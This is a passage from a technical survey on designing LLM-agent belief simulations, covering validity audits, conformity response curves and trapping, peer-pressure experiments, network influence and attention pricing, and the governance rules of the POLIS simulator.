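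*Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) is more reassuring. It tried three prompts and two temperatures on simulated survey respondents, and although accuracy varied, the broad patterns held. One likely reason for the difference is that survey respondents answer alone. With GPT-5.2, Ye and colleagues found that the format of the persona shifted cooperation by 27 points on average against opponents with fixed strategies, and by 75 when two agents played each other. Interaction also magnified the effect for two other models, but shrank it for DeepSeek. Testing a new wording therefore requires complete runs under every rule in the comparison, not just checks on single agents.

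### The PIMMUR principles and what their audit found

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) turns many of these concerns into six requirements for simulations used to make claims about people, and applies them to 576 studies from 350 papers. PIMMUR is an acronym of the six requirements.

| Principle | Requirement | Failing, all studies | Failing, studies of opinion and information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, values, personality or role | 14.6% | 18.4% |
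| Interaction | Agents respond to what other agents do, directly or through a shared environment | 7.4% | 0.5% |
| Memory | Agents carry information from one round to the next | 16.5% | 21.5% |
| Minimal-Control | The prompt does not push agents towards the expected behaviour | 53.3% | 52.6% |
| Unawareness | Agents cannot tell what the experiment is about | 62.3% | 69.6% |
| Realism | Researchers compare the outcome with data on people, not just with a theoretical model | 63.9% | 57.8% |

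In all, 91.1% of the studies failed at least one principle and only 14 satisfied all six. The percentages leave out studies that reported too little to judge, so the true failure rates may be higher.

To test for awareness, the auditors showed six recent models each study's instructions and asked them to work out its purpose. The models guessed correctly in 65.2% of cases, and in 84% for studies of conformity. In an earlier check of 39 papers, older models guessed correctly in 50.8% of cases. The auditors attribute the rise to more capable models, which is plausible, but the two checks used different sets of papers. Guessing a purpose when asked also doesn't mean that a model acts on it during a run.

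The figures for steering are less reliable. The same six models flagged 50.6% of the prompts for pushing agents towards a result, but individual models flagged anywhere from 27% to 72%, and their agreement with human coders on a small sample was only moderate.

Stronger evidence comes from repeating five published experiments with the principles in force. Four of the results changed:

- In a study of fake news, the share of agents believing the story at the end fell from 56% to 33%.
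- Groups of three agents had seemed to obey a theory of social balance, in which the enemy of my enemy is my friend. When they had to infer one another's relationships from conversation, balanced outcomes fell from 61% to 34%. In the original version, some agents had cited the theory by name in their reasoning.
- Messages passed down a chain lost their meaning faster once the prompt stopped asking for accuracy.
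- Agents followed a majority less often when they learned its opinion through discussion than when they read a count.

The fifth result, on the growth of friendship networks, survived. A few agents still collected a large share of the friends.

The herding result needs care in a study of governance rules because people on a forum do see vote counts. Replacing the count with a conversation changes the situation under study, and the agent may have learned less about how many others disagreed with it. The Interaction principle rules out a count the experimenter made up, but POLIS passes because its tally adds up the agents' own votes. As a model of people, POLIS falls short on Realism because He and colleagues don't compare it with human data, though they propose doing so next. Nobody can judge POLIS on Minimal-Control or Unawareness from the paper alone, because it doesn't include the prompts.

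Unawareness is always hard to satisfy in a belief simulation, because at some point the designer has to ask agents which claim they support. The designer can ask indirectly, as Chuang and colleagues did, by having agents write posts that a second model scores, but then has to check that model's scores for mistakes.

None of this applies to groups of AI agents studied in their own right, which *The PIMMUR Principles* explicitly excludes. If a company instructs its agents to defer to experts, that instruction is part of the system, and removing it would mean studying a different system.

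### When an instruction produces the result

The fake-news experiment shows how a prompt can determine a simulation's result. The original instructions told agents to display confirmation bias, the habit of trusting information that fits what one already believes. Belief in the story fell once the auditors deleted that passage. The auditors offer a good rule of thumb, which is that if a simulation still runs without a sentence but the effect disappears, the sentence was producing the effect.

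He and colleagues tested one instruction this way. They explicitly told the agents to consider credibility in some runs and left this out in others, changing nothing else. The instruction modestly but consistently increased support for the true claim, with the largest gain when the evidence was moderately noisy. They conclude that the credibility rule produces most of the effect without the instruction, which is a fair conclusion as far as this instruction goes.

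The test matters most for the instruction that makes ten supporters of the truth very hard to persuade. *The PIMMUR Principles* argues that making most agents highly selfish is legitimate in a study of how selfish people behave, but not in a study of whether people are selfish. By the same reasoning, the ten supporters belong in an experiment on what a steadfast and correct minority can achieve. But in an experiment on whether a governance rule leads agents to the truth, including them builds part of the answer into the setup.

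### What a report must state about its agents

Downes and colleagues reviewed 28 published simulations, asking whether an outsider could rebuild each from the paper and its linked materials. None fully specified its main call to the language model. In 77% of cases, the reader would have to guess how the program built the prompts and interpreted the replies. Full reporting can't guarantee an identical result, because providers change their models and sampling is random, a hazard that *VISA* (2026), a protocol for describing simulations, also acknowledges. It does let others build the same agents. For a study of governance rules, the report should state:

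- the exact version of every model, including any that scores replies, with the provider, the dates of the runs, the temperature and the other sampling settings;
- the full text of the instructions and personas as the agents received them, including the words that make an agent stubborn;
- how many agents start with each combination of claim, confidence and stability;
- what an agent sees each round, in what order, and how much of its own and others' history it keeps;
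- whether agents answer simultaneously or in turn;
- how the program converts a reply into a vote and a confidence figure, what it does with an unreadable reply, and how often that happens;
- the number of runs for each rule, and which other models and wordings the researchers tried;
- where to find the raw replies.

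## Testing how an agent responds to a majority before running the population

A population can settle on a false claim even if each member would usually pick the true one when asked alone. Whether this happens depends largely on how readily an agent abandons its own leaning when it sees that most others disagree. A designer can measure this tendency on a single agent before running the population. Showing the agent eleven different majorities and collecting a hundred answers to each takes 1,100 calls to the model. One POLIS run takes 3,000 calls, and ten runs under each of four rules take 120,000.

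### Measuring the response curve

The designer shows the agent a list of which claim each other member supports, asks which claim it supports, and repeats the question many times. The designer then repeats the test with different shares of members supporting each claim. Plotting how often the agent chooses claim A against the share of other members that support A gives a response curve.

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) measured such curves for nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions. The standard prompt listed 49 other agents in shuffled order, each with a random name and the opinion it supported. The model had no memory of earlier rounds, and the prompt did not include its previous opinion.

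The balance of opinion, m, is the share of agents backing A minus the share backing B. It runs from −1 (everyone backs B) to 1 (everyone backs A), so a 30–70 split in favour of B is m = −0.4. Almost all the measured curves fitted one formula, where P(m) is the probability that the agent chooses A:

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

The function tanh traces an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, so P runs from 0 to 1. The agent's prior bias, h, is measured by the size of the opposing majority that would cancel it. An agent with h = 0.2 leans towards A and becomes equally likely to choose either side when 60% of the others back B (m = −0.2). The agent's conformity, β, sets how steeply the curve rises. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random regardless of the majority, and at a very high β it switches sides abruptly once the majority against A outweighs its bias. With β = 2 and h = 0.2, an agent chooses A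 69% of the time when the others are evenly divided, but only 17% of the time when 80% of them back B.

### From one agent to a trapped population

Suppose that every agent in a large population follows this curve and sees the same balance m. A fraction P(m) of them will choose A next, so the new balance is 2P(m) − 1, which equals tanh[β(m + h)]. The population stops moving when the new balance equals the old one:

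m = tanh[β(m + h)]

Physicists use this self-consistency equation to model magnets. If β is 1 or less, it has a single solution, on the side the agents are biased towards. If β is above 1 and the bias is small, it has three solutions. One is near consensus on the favoured side, one is near consensus on the other, and the third, between them, is a tipping point. A population that starts beyond the tipping point moves to the consensus its members are biased against and stays there.

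A larger bias brings the tipping point and the unfavoured consensus closer together until they merge and disappear. At that moment the curve tanh[β(m + h)] only just touches the straight line m, so the two have the same slope, which is 1. The slope of the curve is β(1 − tanh²[β(m + h)]). Because the tanh equals m at the point of contact, this gives β(1 − m²) = 1, and therefore m = −s, with s = √(1 − 1/β). Putting m = −s back into the self-consistency equation and solving for h gives the largest bias that still allows a trap:

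h_c = s − artanh(s)/β

where artanh is the inverse of tanh.

For β = 2, s is 0.707, artanh(s) is 0.881 and h_c is about 0.27. If every agent is biased towards A with h = 0.2 but 95% start on B, support for B falls to about 94% and stays there. The tipping point at this bias is about 72%, so the population would have moved to a majority for A only if fewer than about 72% of agents had started on B.

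If h is 0.3, the population does not get trapped on B, but it leaves slowly. When all agents update together, 84% of the population is still on B after five rounds and 63% after ten, but the share falls below 3% by the thirteenth. Anyone who stopped the run at round eight would find 77% on B and might report lock-in. The two kinds of agent look similar when tested individually, since they choose A 69% and 77% of the time when the others are evenly divided.

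The boundary rises quickly with conformity:

| Conformity β | Largest bias that allows a trap, h_c | Share of others backing B that cancels this bias | How often the agent chooses A when others are evenly divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.14 | 57% | 60% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 63% | 74% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 72% | 93% |
| 5 | 0.61 | 80% | 99.8% |

At β = 5, agents that almost never choose B when the others are evenly divided can still form a population that stays on B. Interviewing agents in isolation would not reveal this, so the test has to include large majorities against the side the agent prefers.

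The equation assumes a large population of identical agents that all see one another. In a real run, chance can eventually push a trapped population past the tipping point, so "trapped" means stuck for a long time, possibly far longer than the simulation would run.

### What the nine models did

For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in the region where a trap is possible. The share was about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 30% for GPT-5 mini, both small models. To check the region's calculated boundary, De Marzo and colleagues picked 20 pairs at random for each model and ran ten simulations of each, starting with 95% of agents on the side the model was biased against. Populations inside the region tended to stay where they started, and those outside it returned to the favoured opinion, as the curve measured on single agents had predicted.

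One pair of claims was "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Populations of 50 Gemma agents that started evenly split always settled on self-identification. When 70% of the agents started on biological sex classification, some runs ended on each position, and when 90% did, virtually all runs stayed there. With "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", populations of the same model settled on renewable energy from every starting split. Llama 3.1 8B showed no trap on the gender pair, so whether a trap occurs depends on both the model and the pair of claims.

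The final state of a population near a trap can also reflect an influence that is no longer present, even though no agent remembers anything. When De Marzo and colleagues temporarily added agents that never changed their minds, some populations switched sides and did not switch back after those agents were removed. Outside the trapped region, populations returned to their earlier opinion. A designer who introduces stubborn agents or attackers should therefore keep the run going after removing them.

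These are mostly pairs of value-laden opinions, plus a few matters of taste such as cats and dogs. None has a known true answer, and the agents received no evidence about them. The paper calls a population misaligned when it settles against its members' own bias, which does not mean it is wrong. The equation still applies if A is a true claim and B a false one, but the designer has to measure β and h again with the evidence in the prompt. Good evidence for A should act like a larger h. If the model is biased towards the false claim, h is negative, and a consensus on the true claim is the one that may not last.

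The nine models are also no longer current. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, found conformity in six newer ones, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. They asked each model to choose a word to complete a sentence, first alone and then after reading that up to ten other participants had all picked the word it had chosen less often. They repeated each question a hundred times.

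When the model sometimes produced the less favoured word unprompted, ten participants raised that word's share by an average of 49 percentage points, ranging from 33 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. When the word gave the sentence a largely different meaning, its share did not change. Completing sentences is very different from judging factual claims, but the result suggests that agents will conform far more when both claims are plausible than when one is absurd, so a β measured on one pair of claims can't be assumed to hold for another.

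### When one of the answers is right

In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) had four models answer 2,500 multiple-choice questions with known answers. The models first answered alone, then answered again after seeing the answers of six simulated peers. The baseline was a mixed group in which three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. Qu and colleagues call a change from right to wrong a harmful revision and a change from wrong to right a beneficial one.

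When all six peers agreed on the same wrong answer, harmful revision rose 47 percentage points, from 15.6% to 62.9%. When all six agreed on the right answer, beneficial revision rose 19 percentage points, from 32.7% to 51.5%.

Qu and colleagues offer two explanations. First, the peers named an answer without giving reasons, which may be enough to make a model doubt a correct answer but not enough to help it solve a question it had missed. Second, beneficial revision is possible only on questions the model first got wrong, and these are probably harder than those it got right.

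The choice of baseline also contributes, because the mixed group already has three votes for the right answer and only one for each wrong answer. This makes it closer to a unanimous right group than to a unanimous wrong one. Without the baseline, the comparison is between 62.9% and 51.5%, a much smaller gap.

The averages also hide very different models:

| Model | Harmful revision, mixed peers | Harmful revision, all wrong | Beneficial revision, mixed peers | Beneficial revision, all right |
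|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |

Qwen almost always followed a unanimous group, while Gemma rarely changed its answer. Mistral showed the opposite asymmetry, with right peers adding 15.5 points and wrong peers 9.6. A population of Qwen agents would probably adopt its initial majority view, and a population of Gemma agents might hardly change at all, so a comparison of governance rules could give different results in each.

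All four are small open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, ran a similar test on 23 open models of 14 to 70 billion parameters, with four peers and no mixed group:

| Question set | Right answers abandoned for the peers' wrong one | Wrong answers corrected by right peers |
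|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge, multiple choice) | 22.8% | 59.6% |
| GPQA (hard science, multiple choice) | 54.8% | 70.0% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions, no options) | 71.0% | 94.3% |

On all three sets, peers who were right changed more answers than peers who were wrong, so models are not in general easier to mislead than to correct. The rise from top to bottom is probably a more reliable finding. Hussain and Nielbo found that models conform most when they cannot check an answer for themselves, and that a model's size did not predict its conformity. Belief simulations are usually designed so that agents cannot check answers, so it is sensible to assume high conformity until the test shows otherwise.

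Asking for reasons also changes the result. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, step-by-step reasoning cut harmful revision from 63.9% to 36.5% when all peers were wrong, but it also cut beneficial revision from 52.7% to 32.5% when all peers were right. If agents will explain their votes during the run, they should also explain them during the test.

### Making the test resemble the run

Some of what these tests record may be a response to repeated text rather than to other agents. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) stated the same wrong answer six times without attributing it to anyone, and six small open models gave up a correct answer in 66.5% of cases. The figure was 57.4% when each line carried a label such as "Person 1", 79.4% when the lines came from a panel of experts, and 10.3% when the prompt only asked the model to double-check. A designer who wants agents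 to stand in for people should run the unattributed version as a control, because an agent that yields to repeated text isn't showing social influence in the ordinary sense.

The cause matters less in a study of AI systems, but the format still matters. The list in De Marzo and colleagues' prompt repeats the majority's opinion dozens of times, whereas a tally like the one in POLIS gives each total once, so the same model could have a different β with each format. De Marzo and colleagues tried five wordings of their prompt and three temperatures. The curve stayed S-shaped in every test and temperature made little difference, but changing the wording could be enough to move a pair of opinions across the trapping boundary.

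How peers are labelled also affects how often an agent conforms. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open models the same wrong answer from seven peers, and the models conformed in 13.3% of cases. When the prompt placed the model in "Group Blue", conformity was 16.4% if the peers were also in Group Blue and 4.2% if they were in Group Green, although the group names were arbitrary. If a simulation tells agents which camp or profession the others belong to, the test therefore needs to include the same descriptions.

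Plotting the raw answers before fitting a curve is also worthwhile, because a fitted tanh always rises with the majority and would hide any case where a larger majority produces less conformity. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, a 2025 benchmark of conformity, one measure of Llama3-70B's conformity fell from 69.9% to 32.6% as the majority shrank from six peers to three, much as a smooth curve would suggest. But on another measure, Qwen2-72B conformed more when one of the six peers dissented (39.9%) than when all six agreed (30.0%).

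The m in the test should be the balance that agents will see, which depends on the governance rule. Suppose that β is 2, h is 0.2 and 75% of agents back the false claim. Under equal votes, the tally shows 75%, which is beyond the tipping point of 72%, so the population stays trapped. If a rule gives supporters of the true claim more weight, so that the tally shows 65% for the false claim, the same agents will move to the true claim, even though none of them has become better at reading evidence. Giving the extra weight to supporters of the false claim would trap a population that would otherwise have escaped.

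### How group size changes the outcome

Chance also affects which way a population goes, but less so in larger groups. If 75% of the same agents start on the false claim with a public count, the expected share after one round of updates is 77%, about five points beyond the tipping point. In a group of ten, random variation in the agents' choices typically moves the share by 13 points per round, so an escape is quite likely. The typical movement is 4 points with a hundred agents and just over 1 with a thousand. A start at 70%, as in POLIS, would be so close to the tipping point that individual runs of a hundred such agents could go either way.

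Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied group size in a game where agents never see a majority. Two agents meet at random, each says one of two words, and both gain points if the words match. Each agent remembers its last five meetings. Instead of calling the model at every step, Flint and colleagues made a table of how likely it was to say each word after each of the 1,365 possible memories, then used the table to simulate large populations. The results agreed closely with direct runs. The table is used in the same way as the response curve, but it is based on an agent's own history instead of the majority.

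Across four models and eleven word pairs, interaction could strengthen a bias that individual agents had, create one where they had none, or reverse it. GPT-4o agents started with no preference between "White" and "African", but groups of three settled on "African" in 60% of runs, groups of ten in 72%, groups of a hundred in 98% and groups of a thousand in practically all. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but this preference reversed in groups of six or more.

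Above a critical size, every run that reached agreement ended on the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. In small groups, whichever word gets ahead early by chance spreads to everyone, while in large groups these early chance differences average out and the agents' response pattern determines the result. However, large Llama populations did not reliably agree when choosing between "old" and "young", or between "less" and "more".

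Neither word in these pairs is correct, so a predictable outcome is not evidence of truth. Once a population is above its critical size, repeated runs will end on the same claim, whether it is true or false. A pilot with ten agents is therefore a poor guide to a society of a thousand, and designers should vary population size, as He and colleagues did with POLIS.

*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) had earlier used "critical group size" for almost the opposite effect. Its agents could see everyone's opinion, and β fell as groups grew, until the agents could no longer agree in any reasonable time. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) argues that β falls because agents have more trouble detecting a narrow majority in a long list, though they still recognise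 a strong one.

In the 2026 tests by De Marzo and colleagues, the β of three newer models instead held steady or rose between 20 and 500 agents, and their bias tended to shrink. A higher β and a smaller bias both make a trap more likely, so a designer who measures the curve with a list of 50 agents and then runs 500 may underestimate the risk of lock-in.

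## Choosing who sees whom

An agent can only respond to the majority it sees, and the designer decides which majority that is. In POLIS, every agent can read the same public tally, whereas in a network each agent sees only the opinions of its own contacts.

Suppose 60% of a large population backs the false claim and every agent adopts whichever position it sees most others holding. With a public tally, the whole population backs the false claim after one round. If each agent instead sees five others chosen at random each round, about 32% of agents see a majority for the true claim in the first round. The false claim's share therefore rises to 68%, then to 81% and 95% in the next two rounds. Limiting what agents see slows the spread of the false claim, which helps only if better evidence arrives in the meantime.

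Agents can also share their reasons as well as their answers. Jain, Krishnamurthy and Zhang (2025), in *Collaborative QA using Interacting LLMs*, connected 100 agents built from Llama-3.1-8B, gave 35% of them a text containing the answer to a question, and gave the rest texts of mixed quality. On questions about novels, 54% of agents ended with the right answer when they could send only their answers, and 70% did when they could send 100 tokens of text. The standard deviation fell from 0.42 to 0.05, which suggests that populations exchanging only answers often ended up almost entirely right or almost entirely wrong. On questions about facts that had changed since the model's training, accuracy rose less, from 46% to 54%, and outcomes still varied widely.

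### What an agent is shown and what it uses

An agent with fifty contacts may take notice of only two. Liu and colleagues therefore model influence in a network with three quantities:

- **Exposure** is the share of agent i's incoming messages that come from agent j. Older messages can count for less.
- **Social power** measures how central j is as a source. An agent has more of it if many agents read its messages, and more still if those readers are themselves widely read.
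- **Attention width** sets how sharply an agent concentrates on its strongest sources. The paper writes it as β, but w avoids confusion with De Marzo and colleagues' symbol for conformity.

Multiplying i's exposure to j by j's social power gives a score, sᵢⱼ. The share of i's attention that goes to j is then

Cᵢⱼ = sᵢⱼ^(1/w) / Σₖ sᵢₖ^(1/w)

An agent with three sources scored 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 divides its attention in those proportions when the width is 1. At a width of 0.1, the top source gets 99% of the attention. At a width of 10, the three get 35%, 33% and 32%. The full table of these shares is the influence matrix, which replaces the fixed weights in DeGroot's averaging.

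### Effective sample size

The effective sample size is 1/Σq², where q is each agent's influence weight and the weights add up to 1. This is because, if the starting beliefs are independent and each has variance s², the group's final estimate has variance s²Σq², the same as a plain average of 1/Σq² beliefs.

If 100 agents each have a weight of 0.01, Σq² is 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01, and the effective sample size is 100. If one agent has half the weight and the other 99 share the rest equally, Σq² is 0.25 + 99 × (0.5/99)², or about 0.2525, and the effective sample size is about 4.

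This calculation assumes independent errors. If the errors of any two agents have correlation φ, the formula becomes 1/(φ + (1 − φ)Σq²). At the average correlation of 0.39 that Kohli found, the 100 equally weighted agents are equivalent to 2.5 independent ones, and the population with one dominant agent is equivalent to 1.8. Spreading influence evenly therefore helps much less when agents tend to make the same mistakes.

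### Narrow and wide attention

Liu and colleagues prove what happens at both extremes of attention in a fixed network where every agent can reach every other through a chain of contacts.

Narrow attention is harmful when everyone has the same favourite source. Suppose one agent, the hub, is every other agent's top-scoring source, and the hub has a single favourite of its own. As w approaches zero, everyone copies the hub and the hub copies its favourite, so those two agents end up with all the influence and the effective sample size falls to 2. The effective sample size is at most 8 whenever w is no greater than g / ln(2(d − 1)), where d is the largest number of sources any agent has and g is the smallest gap between any agent's best and second-best sources, measured as the log of the ratio of their scores.

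The limit of 8 holds for any population size, but a larger population may need narrower attention for the limit to apply. If everyone hears everyone else and the best source always scores twice as high as the next, w has to be below about 0.13 in a population of 100 and below 0.07 in one of 10,000.

With very wide attention, each agent listens equally to all its contacts. If exposure is mutual, so that i hears j whenever j hears i, the effective sample size approaches (Σd)²/Σd², where d is now each agent's number of contacts. This equals the population size only if every agent has the same number of contacts. If ten agents in a population of a hundred have 50 contacts each and the other ninety have 10, the effective sample size is about 58.

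Liu and colleagues also calculated the effective sample size for networks of 12 agents over a limited number of rounds:

| Type of network | Narrow attention | Wide attention |
|---|---|---|
| A few agents have most of the contacts | 3.0 | 9.8 |
| Contacts assigned at random | 2.8 | 11.1 |
| Small world (mostly local contacts, some distant) | 4.3 | 11.2 |
| Separate communities with some links between them | 6.0 | 11.6 |
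| Everyone has equally many contacts | 12.0 | 12.0 |

Even the random network, which has no designed hub, falls below 3 because some agents are better connected by chance and narrow attention magnifies their advantage.

### Pricing the most popular sources

To stop one source from dominating, Liu and colleagues give each source a penalty, which starts at 1. Each reader divides a source's weight, s^(1/w), by that source's penalty before splitting its attention among the sources. Each reader has one unit of attention per round, and after each round the program multiplies each source's penalty by the total attention that source received.

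Suppose 100 agents each give 60% of their attention to the hub and split the rest equally among the other 99. The hub receives 60 units, so its price rises to 60. Each of the others receives about 0.4, so its price falls to about 0.4. In the next round, the higher price exactly cancels the hub's advantage, and every source gets the same attention. Less uniform networks need more rounds. Once every source receives a total of 1, all agents have equal influence, and the effective sample size equals the population size.

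The main test used HiddenBench, a set of puzzles in which each agent holds different clues and the group has to combine them. Liu and colleagues made the hub insist on a wrong answer and ignore everyone else. With eight agents built from Qwen2.5-7B, the groups solved the following shares of puzzles:

| Condition | Narrow attention (w = 0.1) | Wide attention (w = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Hub insists on a wrong answer | 8% | 73% |
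| The same, with pricing | 67% | 60% |
| Ordinary hub | 58% | 72% |
| Ordinary hub, with pricing | 68% | 77% |

Narrow attention did far more damage when the hub was wrong. Pricing repaired most of that damage. It may have reduced accuracy somewhat when attention was already wide, but 60 discussions per condition are too few to be sure. Results with 24 agents were similar.

Pricing did less well in Werewolf, a game in which villagers try to identify a hidden culprit who makes false accusations from the hub. Groups of 16 never identified the culprit under narrow attention. One price update per round raised their success rate to 18%, but wide attention without pricing reached 59%. However, widening attention lowered accuracy from 55% to 33% when Llama-3.1-8B played HiddenBench with an ordinary hub, perhaps because the model handled the longer prompts poorly.

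These experiments show what happens when a designer, or a feed that ranks messages, hides most of what other agents have written. They aren't evidence that language models have narrow attention of their own, because the width is a setting in the program. The program ranks an agent's sources by influence, adds their messages to the prompt until those sources account for 90% of the total influence, and withholds the rest. With the exposure weights in HiddenBench, the hub alone passes 90% at any width up to 0.3, so the other agents read only the hub's messages. This explains why accuracy with a wrong hub was 7% at a width of 0.3 and 67% at a width of 1.

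To find out which of the messages shown to an agent affect its answer, a designer can reverse one contact's message, leave everything else unchanged, and count how often the answer changes. Repeating this for each contact gives a measured row of the influence matrix.

### When the central agent is competent

A hub that is always wrong is the worst case. Pricing would also reduce the influence of a hub that was usually right. Liu and colleagues describe a version that gives more accurate agents more influence, but it requires knowing in advance how accurate each agent is.

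*Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Han, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested hubs whose goal was to judge correctly. Seven agents judged 448 claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had assessed. In the star network, six agents reported to a hub, whose verdict became the group's. In the other networks, each agent compared verdicts with two to six others for up to ten rounds.

At the best common setting, the star network was right 80% of the time with GPT-3.5, 82% with GPT-4o and 80% with Llama 3.3 70B. The fully connected network was right 78%, 85% and 83% of the time, so neither structure was consistently better. But the program, not the agents, determined how far each agent conformed. It calculated each new verdict from a formula that weighted the agent's own view and its contacts' views by their stated confidence. Without the formula, the fully connected network was five percentage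 points ahead of the star with all three models.

Accuracy also depended on which model was the hub. Groups divided between GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 were right 82% of the time with GPT-4o at the centre and 77% with GPT-3.5 there. For groups divided between Llama 3.3 70B and a related 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 80% with the larger model at the centre and 76% with the smaller. Accuracy was lower with the weaker hub even though three of the other six agents used the stronger model. Han and colleagues report only that the standard errors were below 0.09, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

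Hubs agreed more often with agents built from the same model. The GPT-3.5 hub agreed with the GPT-3.5 agents 81% of the time and with the GPT-4o agents, which were more accurate, 69% of the time. Han and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards familiar reasoning, but shared errors could produce the same pattern.

Fully connected groups that mixed GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o took longer to agree than groups of a single model, and were more accurate when GPT-4o agents were in the majority. Jain and colleagues found that more agents reached the truth when the best-connected ones used an 8-billion-parameter model rather than a 3-billion one, or held the correct documents. Liu and colleagues used a colouring task in which each agent had to choose a different colour from its contacts. Placing two stronger agents at the centre of a 50-agent network instead of at its edge left 10.6 fewer conflicts. The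 advantage disappeared in a 32-agent small-world network, where hubs are not much better connected than other agents.

A simulation that mixes models has to control which models occupy the central positions. Otherwise, a governance rule may look good only because a better model happened to be in one of them.

### When the network hardly matters

In *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network*, Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026) used a simulator called CoevolveSim to vary the network and the mix of models separately. In each run, 48 agents judged one statement about what a drug treats, from a set of 20, half of which were true. For ten rounds, each agent read how many of its contacts agreed, disagreed or were unsure. The study used 16 random networks and 16 small-world networks.

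Some populations used only the general Llama 3.1 8B model. Others combined it with 14 specialists, versions of Llama 3 with extra training in fields such as medicine, chemistry, cybersecurity or storytelling. Savcisens and colleagues measured consensus (the share of agents giving the most common answer) and how much it changed over the run.

Consensus rose by 3 to 4 percentage points when all agents used the general model with randomly assigned professional roles, and by 17 to 19 points with specialists. These figures differed only slightly between random and small-world networks, and matching each specialist's role to its training made no detectable difference. An earlier version of *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network*, with 1,280 runs, reported that specialists more than doubled the shift. The revised version has 2,560 runs and includes networks with a wider range of contacts, because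 the random networks in the original set were denser than the small-world ones.

The shift was larger in the specialist populations because mixing the models created disagreement, and discussion then removed part of it. These populations started with an average consensus of about 70% and never reached the level of the populations built from the general model, 65% of which began in complete agreement and so had no room to rise. The larger shift therefore doesn't mean that specialists agree more. It isn't evidence of expertise either, since most of the specialists had no medical training.

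### Why the results differ

These results conflict less than they appear to, because CoevolveSim tested networks in which Liu and colleagues' theory predicts little effect. Its agents read a count of all their contacts' opinions, so no single message could crowd out the others. The agents also had fairly similar numbers of contacts. Putting the published figures for the 16 random networks into (Σd)²/Σd² gives an effective sample size of 40 to 47 out of 48. None of these networks had a hub like the one in HiddenBench, which every agent heard far more strongly than any other agent.

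The tasks also differed. In HiddenBench, agents had to share clues before the group could find the answer, so a network that blocked sharing was bound to do harm. CoevolveSim's agents held no private clues and passed on no reasons. In Han and colleagues' star network, the hub's competence had to matter because the hub alone gave the group's answer.

Finally, CoevolveSim measures agreement, while the other experiments measure accuracy. Two networks can produce equally strong consensus and still settle on opposite answers.

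CoevolveSim also gives a reason to prefer a public tally when the network has no hubs. Savcisens and colleagues fitted simple statistical models to the runs and found that the population's overall split of opinion predicted how consensus developed slightly better than did the split among each agent's own contacts. In networks this small and well connected, most agents see roughly what a public tally would show.

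A public tally is a sensible starting point for comparing governance rules because no agent gains influence from its position. If a rule gives agents unequal weights, the designer can calculate the effective sample size from those weights in each round. The designer can then test whether the best rule also works with a hub by adding one that starts with the true claim in half the runs and the false claim in the other half.

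## Four governance rules, step by step

POLIS has no network, so only the governance rule can give some agents more influence than others. He et al. compare four rules: No Governance, Social Media Upvote, Web3-style Staking and Credibility Governance. Web3 refers to online services built on blockchains, many of which give people votes in proportion to the tokens they hold.

### The round that all four rules share

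1. Each agent reads a noisy progress figure for both lines of research and, under three of the rules, a social signal. Both describe the end of the previous round.
2. The agent chooses a line to support and states how confident it is.
3. The program multiplies each vote by the agent's influence weight and adds up the results. A line's share of the weighted votes becomes its share of research resources.
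4. The program works out how much progress those resources bought, updates any records the rule keeps on the agents, and computes the next social signal.

All agents vote at once, so none of them sees another's choice from the same round. The weight in step 3 combines any stake or credibility from earlier rounds with the confidence the agent has just stated.

### The rules in one table

The table uses a for an agent's confidence, b for its stake and c for its credibility. For each line of research, r is its share of the weighted votes, π its progress and Θ its social signal. The symbol Δ means the change since the previous round. Confidence starts at 0.5, stakes and credibility at 1, and Credibility Governance's social signal at 0. The numbers are those printed in the POLIS paper.

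| | No shared signal | Equal upvotes | Stake-weighted votes | Credibility Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence weight | 1 | 1 | a × b | a × e^(2c) |
| What agents see besides the progress figures | Nothing | Each line's share of votes | Each line's share of stake-weighted votes | Each line's recent gain or loss of support |
| What earns influence | Nothing | Nothing | Progress of the line the agent backs | A rise in the social signal of the line the agent backs |
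| Update to the agent's record | None | None | new b = b + 0.1 × (a × b) × Δπ | new c = c + 0.1 × ΔΘ × e^(−0.5r) |
| Social signal | None | Θ = r | Θ = r | new Θ = 0.6 × old Θ + 0.4 × (Δr × q − g × B) |
| Supporter quality, q | None | None | None | Average credibility of the line's supporters |
| Penalty on poorly backed surges, B | None | None | None | S(h × Δr) × (1 − q) |
| Early-supporter bonus | None | None | None | The factor e^(−0.5r) in the credibility update |

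When there is no shared signal, agents read the evidence and vote, and their votes still influence where resources go. The upvote rule adds only a public vote count.

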